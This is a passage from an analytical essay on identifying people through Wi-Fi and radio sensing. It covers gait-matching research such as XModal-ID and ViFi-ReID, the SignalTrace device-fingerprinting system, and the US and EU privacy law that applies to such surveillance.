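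A video and a Wi-Fi signal have no obvious features in common, so XModal-ID calculates the Wi-Fi signal that the walk in the video would have produced. For each video frame, existing software estimates a three-dimensional mesh of 2,300 points on the surface of the body. XModal-ID then simulates this body walking away from a transmitter and receiver, and adds up the signals that would arrive:

s(t) = g(T, R) + Σₘ Aₘ Gₘ g(T, xₘ) g(xₘ, R)

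T and R are the positions of the transmitter and receiver, and xₘ is the position of point m on the body at time t. The function g describes how a wave weakens and shifts in phase as it travels between two positions. As before, the channel is a sum of paths. The first term is the direct signal, and the sum that follows adds one reflection for each point on the body with a clear line to both devices. Aₘ accounts for the size of the body part, and is three times as large for the torso as for the rest of the body. Gₘ is greatest where the surface is angled to reflect the wave towards the receiver.

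In the real building, the receiver records only the magnitude of the channel state information (CSI), without its phase. XModal-ID converts both the real and the simulated signal into spectrograms, which show how strongly the signal fluctuates at each frequency from moment to moment. A body part moving at speed v produces fluctuations at this frequency:

f = |ψ|v/λ

The experiment used a wavelength λ of 5.8 cm. The factor ψ depends on the direction of movement, and its magnitude is close to 2 when somebody walks straight towards or away from the equipment. With ψ near 2, a torso moving at 0.72 m/s appears as a bright band at 25 Hz, with the micro-Doppler traces of the legs above it.

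The walker's route is unknown, so ψ is too. The system therefore searches for a stretch of at least three seconds in which the torso's apparent speed hardly changes, which suggests the person is walking straight towards or away from the equipment. It uses only the stretches in which the person walks away, because these show gait more clearly. A wall weakens the reflections but doesn't change their frequencies, so the gait remains readable as long as the reflections are stronger than the noise.

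XModal-ID then calculates 12 features from each spectrogram, including average torso speed, stride length, the rhythm of the steps and the mix of speeds in each of the four phases of the gait cycle. A small neural network combines the 12 differences between the video and Wi-Fi features into a similarity score.

The network thus learns which differences matter rather than how particular people walk, so it can compare people who were not in its training data. BFId, the Karlsruhe system, could recognise only people whose walks it had already recorded by radio, whereas XModal-ID needs only a suitable video of a person, who may never have been near a Wi-Fi sensor before.

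### Eight strangers behind a wall

Korany and colleagues recruited 18 people, trained the network on ten of them and tested it on the other eight. They also used different places for training and testing. In three of the five Wi-Fi test areas, a wall of plywood or plasterboard separated the walker from the equipment. The team filmed the test subjects in another location and combined the recordings into 2,256 pairs, each containing one Wi-Fi signal and one person's video.

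In one test, the system classified whether a Wi-Fi signal and a video came from the same person. In another, it compared a Wi-Fi signal with videos of all eight people and ranked the people by similarity. Random guessing would rank the right person first 12.5% of the time.

| Setting | Pairs judged correctly | Right person first | In top two | In top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker in view, straight path | 88% | 78% | 90% | 96% |
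| Through a wall, straight path | 86% | 78% | 93% | 98% |
| Through a wall, winding path | 82% | 69% | 86% | 96% |
| All areas | 85% | 75% | 90% | 97% |

The wall made almost no difference on straight paths, as expected from the argument about frequencies. Scores were lowest in a lounge where people took more complicated routes.

This is stronger evidence than most tests of radio identification provide, because the people and places were both new to the system. But there were only eight people, and the 2,256 pairs are combinations of their walks, so the number of pairs is little help in estimating how often two strangers walk alike. The eight people's walking speeds also varied a good deal (mean 1.43 m/s, standard deviation 0.26 m/s), which would have made them easier to tell apart.

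The robbery scenario would be harder. The team used about 19 seconds of video per person, filmed from the side as they walked a straight path. CCTV often looks down from a corner, and a robber running out of a shop moves differently from the same person crossing a living room. The system also assumes that one person is walking alone. It cannot match someone who sits still, and if several people walked at once, their traces would mix. Custance and colleagues could not solve that problem with cheap sensors. Korany and colleagues note that plywood and plasterboard make up about 90% of the walls in American homes and small commercial buildings, but they did not test brick or concrete.

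### How much a match proves

The chance that a match is right depends on how many people the system compares, so an accuracy of 85% does not mean that a match has an 85% chance of being right.

Suppose the system correctly says "yes" to 85% of pairs that show the same person (its sensitivity) and correctly says "no" to 85% of pairs that show different people (its specificity). The published figure is the average of these two rates, so the real ones may differ. The police have a video of one suspect, and a radio sensor records N people walking past one at a time, including the suspect. On average, the system produces 0.85 correct matches and 0.15 × (N − 1) false ones, so the share of matches that are correct is:

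0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15 × (N − 1))

With 1,000 people, the system wrongly matches about 150 of them, and a match is right only about 0.6% of the time. With eight people, it wrongly matches about one, and a match is right about 45% of the time. With two people, such as a couple living together, a match is right 85% of the time.

A camera can narrow 1,000 candidates to eight without analysing anyone's gait. If CCTV shows that only eight people entered a building before a radio sensor upstairs detected someone walking, the walker is probably one of them. This narrowing improves the odds of identifying the walker by a factor of about 143, whereas the gait match improves them by a factor of less than six. Most of the evidence linking a trace to a person can therefore come from knowing who was nearby at the time, and even a mediocre gait system becomes useful once a camera has narrowed the candidates.

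Ranking the candidate videos works better than giving each one a yes-or-no answer. If two of eight videos pass the threshold, a yes-or-no test treats them as equally good matches, even when one fits the radio signal much better. Ranking uses that difference, which helps explain why XModal-ID put the right person first among eight candidates 75% of the time.

A ranking always puts someone first, even when the walker isn't in any of the videos. The yes-or-no test can reject all eight candidates, and Korany and colleagues suggest using it to detect intruders. At 85% specificity, though, a stranger would have a 73% chance of being wrongly matched to at least one of the eight, assuming the errors are independent. Repeating the test on another day might not help, because two people who walk alike will probably still walk alike then.

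### Learning the match from paired recordings

XModal-ID relies on a physical model of how a body reflects radio waves. In *ViFi-ReID*, Mao, Tan and colleagues (2024) instead trained software on examples to match radio traces to video. They recorded 20 people in three indoor scenes with a camera and Wi-Fi equipment running together, and collected 1,380 video clips, each with five seconds of CSI. The participants included children and older people, and some wore masks or changed clothes between scenes.

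One neural network converts each video into a list of 768 numbers, and another does the same for each Wi-Fi recording. During training, the program moves the two lists closer together when the recordings show the same person and further apart when they don't, a method called contrastive learning. It also picks out the most similar recordings of different people and trains on those, since they are the easiest to confuse. To match a Wi-Fi recording to a person on video, the program finds the video whose list is closest to the Wi-Fi recording's list.

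Given a Wi-Fi recording, the software's first choice of video showed the right person 85.87% of the time. From video to Wi-Fi, the figure was 84.78%. Without the training that aligned the two kinds of data, the figures were 10.87% and 8.70%.

These scores are higher than XModal-ID's, but the test may have been easier. Mao and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the people in the test from the training data. They also filmed people during the Wi-Fi recordings, so the software may have matched the timing of movements, such as a turn after two seconds, as well as the person. XModal-ID could not do this, because its videos and Wi-Fi signals came from different walks in different places. The four percentages for matching between video and Wi-Fi are consistent with a test of only 92 recordings, where one mistake would change the score by about one percentage point.

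The same study shows how linkage differs from ordinary fusion. When the software had both video and Wi-Fi for every recording, its first choice was right 96.36% of the time, slightly less than the 98.18% it achieved with video alone. Wi-Fi was useful for recognising a person where there was no camera, not for picking out someone the camera could already see. Mao and colleagues want a security system to use it this way to keep track of people as they move between areas with only cameras and areas with only routers.

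Few other researchers have worked on this problem. Zhao's 2025 review lists 12 recent systems that combine Wi-Fi with another sensor, and *ViFi-ReID* is the only one designed for re-identification. The newer dataset *XGait* includes more than 22,000 walks by 27 people, but its developers used the camera only to establish the path each person took. The evidence for cross-modal matching by gait therefore comes mainly from two small experiments, and neither tested it in a crowd.

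### SignalTrace

Phones, watches and headphones broadcast device identifiers, which a receiver beside a camera can record at the moment the camera photographs the person or their car. This can link a radio trace to the person on camera without relying on gait.

ELSAG SignalTrace, a police system from the Italian defence and security company Leonardo, does this with number plates. It drew wide attention in June 2026 through 404 Media's *This Company Will Add Phone, AirPod, and Smartwatch Trackers to License Plate* *Readers*. The company describes a process with four stages:

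1. Sensors at the roadside or elsewhere pick up signals from phones, smartwatches, fitness trackers, radio tags and other devices, and record the time and place.
2. Software looks for devices that repeatedly turn up together and treats each such group as an "electronic fingerprint".
3. Where a sensor stands near a number-plate camera, the software links the group to the plate.
4. Investigators search the stored records, or set an alert for the next time the group appears.

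Leonardo's *SignalTrace* product page gives an example of how a combination of common devices can distinguish one car from others. Of 100 cars, 70 may contain an iPhone, but only one contains a particular version of the iPhone 13, an Audi radio, Bose headphones, a Garmin watch and a key finder, and has the plate ABC-1234.

Some sensors can work without a camera, which Leonardo presents as a way to cover a wider area at lower cost. It says the system also works in subways and shopping malls. One camera on a main road could therefore link a license plate to a group of devices, and sensors without cameras could track those devices after their owners had parked and walked away.

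The bystanders in this case are often passengers. Bennett, who studies data governance at Indiana University, describes two colleagues who share a car to work. After enough trips, the system may associate the passenger's watch with the driver's plate. If the watch later appears beside a car under investigation, the police have a lead to the passenger, whose name is in no vehicle record. Oberoi (2026), in *Forget Flock*, points out that a suspect's devices can also draw attention to the car of somebody who gives the suspect a lift.

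Repeated proximity can also reveal relationships. Bennett cites a study of 94 people whose phones recorded their calls and used Bluetooth to detect other phones nearby. Using those records, the researchers correctly classified 95% of the friendships that both people had reported. The study did not involve SignalTrace, and the phones collected much richer data than a roadside sensor would, but SignalTrace also looks for devices that travel together. Leonardo advertises SignalTrace's ability to find convoys. A family on the school run or a group of friends going to a protest would produce much the same pattern as a convoy.

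### Whether a nameless signal identifies anyone

Leonardo says it designed SignalTrace to respect people's rights. According to the company, the system does not decrypt or read anything on the devices, stores the data until an investigator makes a specific request, and allows an alert only after a criminal investigation has identified the signature. According to an explanatory sheet, electronic signatures "by themselves, do not identify a person".

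Oberoi replies that the system doesn't work with the signatures alone. It is meant to combine them with number plates, which lead to registered owners. Bennett argues that police could also work out who owns a device from the home it is outside overnight or the other devices it travels with. The company's marketing supports the critics. According to The Deep Dive's *Leonardo's SignalTrace Could Let Police Plate Readers Track Your Devices*, when Leonardo announced a patent for EOC Plus (SignalTrace's earlier name) in May 2024, it described the system as a way of identifying people of interest from their devices.

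The sensors have to record everybody's movements in advance, because nobody can know which devices will matter to a future case. The promise to leave the data alone until an investigator asks for it only limits who can look at the records. Hidalgo and Jang, of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, object that the sensors record pedestrians too, and without a warrant. The courts have yet to settle whether police need one.

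Schneier (2026), in *Enhanced License Plate Tracking*, agrees that the extra collection is bad but thinks it "pales in comparison" to what smartphones already collect about their owners. That is probably true of the amount of data, but police who run their own sensors don't need to ask a phone company for the records.

### Reports from Maryland and New York

SignalTrace may already be in use on a small scale. Carscoops' *New Tech Can Link Your Phone And Dog's Collar To Your License* (2026) reports that the consultant Ryan O'Horo identified several apparent installations in Oxon Hill, Maryland, and that they serve the Prince George's County police. O'Horo knows of no others. Bennett adds that the predecessor product appears on an official New York State contract price list, which shows that public agencies could order it but not whether any did.

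Other reports describe the system as not yet in use. Oberoi wrote on 12 August that it wasn't "out in the real world just yet", and on 19 October Richman (2026), in *License Plate Readers Will Soon Be Able To Track Your Phone*, still described it as a future system. The Maryland report is more specific, but it relies on one consultant's identification of the equipment and doesn't show what the police do with the data. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Surveillance Tech Links Phones to License Plates, Raising Privacy Concerns*, lists SignalTrace as a hazard with no documented harm so far.

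O'Horo also doubts some claims about the system's reach. Its flat antenna probably can't receive the frequencies that most tyre-pressure sensors use, and vets' scanners read pet microchips from only a few centimetres away. Phones, headphones and Bluetooth pet collars are more plausible targets. Even these don't transmit all the time, and they switch between channels, so a sensor has only the second or two that a car takes to pass to pick up a transmission on the right frequency.

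### How far changing addresses help

To prevent this kind of tracking, most modern phones also broadcast a random hardware address instead of a permanent one and replace it regularly, for Bluetooth often about every 15 minutes. Two sensors that a car passes five minutes apart may record the same address for a phone in the car, but the next day the phone looks like a different device.

This matters because a location record reveals most when someone can link its points. Bennett cites a study of the mobile-phone records of 1.5 million people, in which four points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95% of them. The researchers already knew which points belonged to the same phone. Changing a device's radio address is meant to keep roadside sensors from making that link.

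Changing a phone's address protects its owner less when other devices travel with it. A Tile tag on the driver's keys, older headphones or the car's own electronics may keep the same address. A system that recognises the tag can add the phone's new address to the group of devices each time the two pass together. Leonardo's example also lists makes and models instead of individual addresses. If a device broadcasts its type, the type stays the same when the address changes. If each of five types of device were found independently in one car in ten, only one car in 100,000 would contain all five. In practice the combination would be less distinctive, because people who own one Apple product often own several.

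Addresses that change should therefore make it difficult to follow one up-to-date phone for days, but they protect a car with several devices in it much less. How well SignalTrace handles these changes in practice is unknown, and Leonardo's product page gives no accuracy figures.

### Using a phone to label its owner's walk

Leaving every device at home defeats SignalTrace, but it may not defeat the observer Todt and colleagues describe, who has already used a person's phone to learn how that person walks. Suppose a regular customer's phone joins a café's Wi-Fi on each visit. The router receives the phone's address and can record at the same time how the customer's body disturbs the signal on the way to the counter. The address labels each recording automatically, so the observer doesn't need the camera that developers use for labelling.

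After enough visits, the café can train software to recognise the customer's walk. If the customer later comes past without a phone, the software compares the new trace with the labelled ones. The café can get the customer's name from a card payment, the email address they gave to log in, or a camera over the till.

Random addresses give little protection here. Phones usually reuse the same random address whenever they rejoin a network, so that the network can recognize them, though some can change it every few weeks. The café therefore gets a stable label, but a sensor across the street does not. Somebody who walks past without joining the network is harder to label, unless they wear a watch or earbuds with a fixed address.

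Training needn't take many visits. BFId remained over 90% accurate with about eight training walks per person, although all the walks came from a single session. Real labels would also contain mistakes, because people lend their phones, leave them on tables and arrive with friends. Nobody appears to have tested the whole process, from labelling people by their phones to recognizing them without one.

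A nameless gait trace can also be labelled later, if the same person returns with a phone and the system recognises their gait. Similarly, two addresses detected with the same gait probably belong to the same phone, so a good enough gait system could undo the protection that changing addresses provides. Such a match might be informative among a café's 30 regulars, but because of the base rates, most matches among thousands of passers-by would be wrong.

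For now, the labels would probably be useful only near the equipment that collected them. BFId's accuracy collapsed when the antennas moved, so the café's software probably wouldn't recognise its customer outside another shop. XModal-ID's method depends less on the position of the equipment, because it reduces each walk to features such as stride length. It also never needs a phone. If a child has never owned a phone, the café has no phone address to record, but a camera that films the child walking to the counter could provide the label instead.

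## Whether the law protects people who never agreed

Different laws apply to a police officer, a café owner and a neighbour using the same receiver. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, including the police. Officers usually need a warrant to conduct a search, and a magistrate grants one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't limit conduct that isn't a search, so most disputes about new equipment are about whether using it counts as one. Private companies and neighbours come under privacy statutes instead.

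### A radar at the wall

In January 1992, federal agents in a car parked near Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon pointed a thermal imager at the house. The garage roof and one side wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The agents used the scan, along with tips and utility bills, to get a search warrant, and they found more than 100 plants.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan itself was a search. Under its rule, police conduct a search when they use technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, "at least" where the technology is not "in general public use". The government had argued that the imager measured only heat on the outside of the house and revealed nothing intimate. The majority answered that every detail of a home is intimate,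 and that even a crude imager might show when somebody takes a nightly bath. It also wanted the rule to cover equipment still in development, and in a footnote it mentioned a "Radar Flashlight" for detecting people through walls.

This reasoning closely fits radio sensing, so police could not defend a warrantless radar scan by arguing that it produces no picture or shows only whether someone is there.

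The qualification about general public use is the weak point in *Kyllo*. Justice Stevens, dissenting, called it "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He noted that anyone could already rent a thermal imager by phone. Comcast alone has now made motion sensing available to tens of millions of households, so a prosecutor could argue that Wi-Fi sensing is in general public use and that *Kyllo* no longer covers it.

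That argument has gaps. People mostly use Wi-Fi sensing to monitor their own homes, and they still rarely point a receiver at a stranger's. The words "at least" also mean that the majority ruled only on uncommon equipment and left open whether common equipment escapes the rule. In 2018 a federal appeals court applied *Kyllo* to electricity meters that sent readings to a city utility in Naperville, Illinois, every 15 minutes. It held that collecting the readings was a search because they reveal what people do at home, and it did not treat adoption by part of the utility industry as general public use. But it found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not collecting the data to prosecute anyone.

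Courts have said less about radar itself. In *United States v. Denson* (10th Cir. 2014), officers with an arrest warrant used a handheld Doppler radar outside a house in Wichita, Kansas. The radar detected someone inside, and the officers entered and found Steven Denson and some guns. The federal appeals court wrote that using such a device without a warrant raises "grave Fourth Amendment questions". It left those questions undecided because it found that the officers' other evidence, which Denson acknowledged they had discovered independently of the radar, was enough to give them probable cause to think he was at home. The utility account was in his name, he had reported no recent earnings, and the electricity meter was spinning fast on a weekday morning.

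The police had also searched the rest of the house in case somebody dangerous was hiding there, although the radar had suggested that only one person was inside. The judges accepted that a radar reading could remove the justification for such a search. They could not say that it had done so here, because nobody had shown how far into the house the radar worked or whether it could tell one person from several. The technical limits that sceptics emphasise can therefore affect a bystander's rights.

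*Kyllo* makes it very likely that a radar scan of a home is a search. An officer who presses the device against the wall may also be trespassing, which is a separate ground for objecting. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they brought a drug-sniffing dog onto a porch. Emergencies such as a hostage-taking can still justify a scan without a warrant.

Visitors have weaker protection than residents. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota v. Olson* (1990) that an overnight guest can expect privacy in the host's home. In *Minnesota v. Carter* (1998) it denied that protection to two men who had spent a couple of hours packaging cocaine in an apartment. A friend who stays for dinner falls between these cases. Radar detects all these visitors in the same way, but some may be unable to challenge its use in court.

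### Motion logs from a provider

Police may not need a radar to find out when people were moving around a house if an internet provider has a log of the motion. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in bank records or in the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give this information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it strictly, a motion log would be unprotected too.

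The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained at least seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search, because people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices and can hardly avoid creating the records. It described the decision as narrow and did not extend it to security cameras or to other business records that incidentally reveal someone's location.

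On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding that police conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location history from Google, even though it covered only two hours. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police had used a warrant to ask Google for the location of every phone within 150 metres of the bank around that time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, more data on nine of those, and finally three names, including Chatrie's. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the evidence against Chatrie will probably remain admissible even if the warrant was invalid, because the officers relied on it in good faith. The article adds that the ruling would probably also cover location data from other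 companies' apps.

Parts of *Chatrie* would help someone whose movements are in a Comcast log. The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to matter, and the majority replied that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much information police obtain. The majority also relied on *United States v. Karo* (1984), which held that tracking a beeper into a private house was a search because it could reveal whether an object or person was there at a particular time. A motion log can reveal much the same. It also describes the inside of a home, where constitutional protection is strongest, whereas the search in *Chatrie* began with the area around a bank.

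Other parts of the opinion would help the police. The majority rejected the argument that users had voluntarily shared their location by turning on an optional feature, because smartphones are indispensable and using them means using their apps. But nobody needs a motion-sensing router to take part in modern life. Radauskas (2026), in *Xfinity's new WiFi Motion feature turns your router into a police informant*, points out that a subscriber who turns the feature on creates a timestamped record of household movement. A prosecutor could call turning it on a deliberate choice, and Comcast's terms, which allow disclosure in an investigation, would strengthen that argument.

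They are a poor argument against a guest, who chose nothing and accepted no terms. But under both the majority's approach in *Chatrie* and Justice Gorsuch's, a guest has less claim to the record than the subscriber does, even if the guest is the person it describes. The majority emphasised that people treat their location history as a personal journal, which they can consult and edit. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, would ask whether the records were the person's own "papers" or "effects". A guest has no account with Comcast, cannot open the log and may not know it exists.

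The log may not contain names either, and police may learn only that somebody moved near the spare-room speaker at 02:10. That probably doesn't make obtaining the log any less of a search. *Chatrie* rejects the idea that whether police conducted a search depends on what they found, because an officer can't know that in advance.

The federal Stored Communications Act adds some protection. It generally bars communications providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, with exceptions for emergencies and for customers who consent. If the Act covers motion logs, Comcast may claim that the subscriber consented by accepting the terms. The consent exception requires only the customer's agreement, not that of everyone the record describes. Police can also bypass the provider by asking the subscriber to show them the app. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the Supreme Court held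 that one resident cannot let police search a shared home if another is present and objects, but a flatmate who doesn't know about the log cannot object to its disclosure.

### Identifiers collected at the roadside

No court appears to have ruled on a system such as SignalTrace, which records the identifiers of devices in passing cars. The closest precedents concern automated license plate readers, especially the networked cameras made by Flock, and judges disagree about those.

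For years courts allowed police to search plate-reader records without a warrant because a car on a public road is in plain view. On 1 October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, departed from that approach (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*). A deputy had searched Flock's national plate-reader database for Melisa Kyle's car, largely because it had a California plate, and later found methamphetamine in the car. Hill excluded the evidence, repeatedly citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* and observing that phones also move about in public.

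*Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and refused to exclude plate-reader evidence. Another federal judge had ruled in January that using the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, was not a search, because they record drivers only at fixed points and so don't capture all of their movements. In a friend-of-the-court brief, summarised in its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the Policing Project urged the appeals court to overturn that decision.

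The rulings do not correspond to the amount of data collected. The Norfolk cameras photographed one plaintiff's car 475 times in four and a half months (WHRO, 2026).

| Records | Average location points per day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone masts (*Carpenter*) | 101 | Yes |
| Google location history (*Chatrie*) | About 720 | Yes |
| Plate readers, Norfolk plaintiff | About 3.5 | No, under appeal |
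| Plate readers, Oklahoma defendant | About 2 | Yes |

Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases suggest the readers are unconstitutional. Flock told Smalley that Hill's ruling conflicts with most decisions in similar cases. Both claims can be true, because many of the decisions in Flock's favour came before *Chatrie*.

A defendant has better arguments against being tracked by a device identifier than by a plate. The law requires drivers to display a plate, and anyone can read it, but nobody can see a watch's Bluetooth address. A watch can also be tracked after its owner leaves the car and walks into a shopping centre. Bennett reports that the patent behind SignalTrace describes targets that may be people or vehicles. That would make it harder for police to claim that they were only tracking cars. Police who run their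 own sensors also cannot rely on the third-party doctrine, because nobody has handed the data to a company first.

The police could reply that the devices broadcast openly, that a sensor covers only one spot, and that the devices' changing addresses leave gaps in the record. The Norfolk appeal will be important here because it is before the Fourth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in both Virginia and Maryland. A consultant identified what appear to be SignalTrace sensors in Maryland.

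Even a complete victory for drivers might do little for passengers and pedestrians. Hill's ruling concerned a deputy's search of the database. If only the search requires a warrant, police can still record everybody's devices and keep the data for later searches. Courts usually enforce the Fourth Amendment by excluding evidence from a trial, which doesn't help people who are never charged. They can sue, but only if they learn about the search.

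Legislators could regulate the collection itself. Several tried to restrict plate readers in 2026:

- In Colorado, a bill that would have required a warrant for historical plate-reader data failed in April, the Institute for Justice (2026) announced.
- Pennsylvania legislators introduced three bills, which range from a ban on fixed cameras to heavier penalties for unauthorised access, according to News From The States' *Bipartisan legislative proposals would limit the use of Flock cameras in Pa.* (2026).
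- Two groups of US lawmakers introduced bills in late September and early October, as Arntz (2026) describes in *Proposed anti-Flock bills could spell trouble for license plate readers*.
- A Utah draft from November would make police disclose more about how they use plate readers, according to KSL's *Utah lawmakers unveil draft legislation aimed at regulating police use of surveillance technology*.

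Anger about cameras, not Wi-Fi sensing, prompted these proposals. A law that applies only to cameras that read license plates will not cover a sensor that records only phones and headphones.

### When a radio trace is personal data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whether or not they are customers. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and the preamble counts singling somebody out as a way of identifying them. A café system that recognises "visitor 17" every morning therefore probably processes personal data, even if the owner never learns the visitor's name, whereas a lamp that responds to any movement and keeps no record probably does not.

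The law may not cover companies that receive only coded data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a banking authority, that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. A sensing company could use this argument if it received gait traces without names or addresses. The café would find the argument harder to make, because it can see visitor 17 at the counter.

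Biometric data receive stronger protection. Article 4 defines them as data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Gait is a behavioural characteristic, so a template of how someone's walk disturbs a Wi-Fi signal can qualify. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The same recording might fall under Article 9 if a shop uses it to recognise visitors but not if the shop only counts them. Article 9 also covers health data, which could include breathing pauses or falls.

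The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, covers re-identification without names in its guidance on video. The Board says a shop is carrying out biometric identification if it stores templates to recognise returning customers and show them tailored advertisements. It also says that a hotel whose cameras recognise consenting VIP guests needs every other guest's consent, because the system has to analyse their faces to find out that they are not VIPs. The same reasoning would apply to a radio system used to pick out one regular customer among everyone who walks past.

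### A legal basis for sensing a passer-by

Anyone who processes personal data under the GDPR needs one of six legal bases. A company can hardly get consent from somebody on the pavement, and a passer-by has no contract with the café. A private company therefore has to rely on legitimate interests, which means showing that it has a lawful purpose, that the processing is necessary for that purpose, and that the person's own interests do not outweigh the company's. Counting customers might pass this test if the system discards the signal at once, but it is hard to call the radio traces necessary if an infrared beam over the door would count them just as well. Recognising people by gait also needs an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interests is not one.

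Householders are often exempt from these requirements because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. The Court of Justice limited this exemption in *Ryneš* (2014). After attackers had broken his windows, František Ryneš put up a camera that recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The Court held that the exemption did not cover a camera that filmed public space, though it accepted that protecting his family and property might be a legitimate interest.

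Sensing that reaches into the street or the flat next door seems to fall outside the household exemption, as Ryneš's camera did. Ryneš could have turned his camera away from the footpath, but a router's signals spread in all directions, and its owner may not know where the sensing stops. Inside the home, the exemption leaves guests with little protection against their host. However, according to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for household processing, so a guest might have rights against the internet provider but not against the host.

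Regulators have dealt mainly with systems that track phones. In 2017 France's highest administrative court upheld the data protection authority's refusal to let the advertising company JCDecaux count pedestrians by their phones' addresses at La Défense, near Paris. The court did not accept that JCDecaux's plan to scramble the addresses would make the data anonymous, because the company could still have recognised a returning phone. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the city of Enschede €600,000 for counting shoppers with Wi-Fi sensors. It found that the city could have followed individual phones over time, although that had not been the purpose. Enschede contested the fine, so the case is better evidence of the regulator's view than of settled law.

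Like JCDecaux's scrambled address, a stable gait template contains no name but shows that the same person has returned.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive is a poorer fit. It generally requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a person's phone or computer. That rule may cover systems that collect device identifiers, but it doesn't protect people without a device. It is also unclear whether the directive covers capturing beamforming reports, since the client device sends these out by itself. A proposed replacement would have expressly addressed signals that devices emit, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

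### Identification and emotion under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules about particular uses. Its preamble lists gait and heart rate among the characteristics that biometric identification can rely on, so using radio instead of a camera does not avoid the Act. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. It also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, unless they are for medical or safety reasons. An employer who used radar to detect anger in staff would break this rule even if the results were inaccurate.

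Neither ban covers cafés or homes. The Act classifies remote identification and emotion recognition in such places as high-risk, so suppliers have to test and document these systems. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act also set 2 August 2026 as the date when anyone using an emotion-recognition system must start telling the people exposed to it.

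The Act defines biometric identification as establishing someone's identity by comparing their data with a database. If police recognise an unnamed protester from an earlier radio trace, it isn't clear whether they have established an identity or only matched two recordings. The GDPR's idea of singling out covers that situation better. Police are subject to a separate EU data protection directive, but it defines personal data similarly.

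### Three American states

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses, so a bystander's rights depend largely on the state. Illinois has the best-known biometric law, passed in 2008, but it applies only to fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, so it does not cover gait. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) and California's consumer privacy law both list gait patterns that contain identifying information.

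| | Illinois | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover gait? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone recognised but never named | Not protected, since gait is not covered | Probably protected | Probably protected, but perhaps not by the biometric rules |
| What the company must do | Get written consent for listed biometrics | Get consent, unless the person requested a service that needs the data | Give notice and let people limit some uses |
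| Can individuals sue? | Yes | Yes | Only over certain data breaches |

Washington and California both protect a consumer "however identified", including by a unique identifier, which could cover someone known only as visitor 17. California's definition of biometric information is narrower. It covers data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, "to establish individual identity". A company could argue that recognising an unnamed visitor does not establish identity.

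Washington's law is the strongest of the three for a passer-by. It covers small businesses too, and counts both vital signs and biometrics as health data. A passer-by has not requested anything, so the café would need consent. But the law excludes people acting as employees, so it would not protect the café's staff, or a care worker detected by a sensor in a client's bathroom. California's law covers employees, but a small café is unlikely to meet its thresholds for revenue or data.

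In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law protects non-users as well as users. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook turned each face into a string of numbers, called a face signature, to check whether it matched a user who had agreed to face recognition. A lower court had found it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from people it had no contact with, and the appeals court disagreed. Zellmer still lost, because Facebook's face signatures could not identify him. A sensing company that compares everybody with a list and discards the data of anyone who doesn't match could make the same argument, though the European regulators' hotel example leads to the opposite result.

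The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever the technology. In 2015 it brought a case against Nomi, which had tracked shoppers through their phones' Wi-Fi signals and collected data on about nine million devices in nine months. The Commission objected because Nomi had promised a way to opt out in shops and had not provided one. It did not challenge tracking people without their consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A company whose radio system made similar mistakes could face a similar ban.

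These business laws do little about a neighbour who records Wi-Fi signals through a wall. In *Joffe v. Google*, a federal appeals court held in 2013 that the federal wiretap law could apply to Google, whose Street View cars had collected emails and passwords from unencrypted home networks. But beamforming reports contain no messages, so the wiretap law may not protect them. Using them to stalk someone could still break stalking laws, but the victim would have to discover the receiver before those laws could help.

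### Consent from people who don't know

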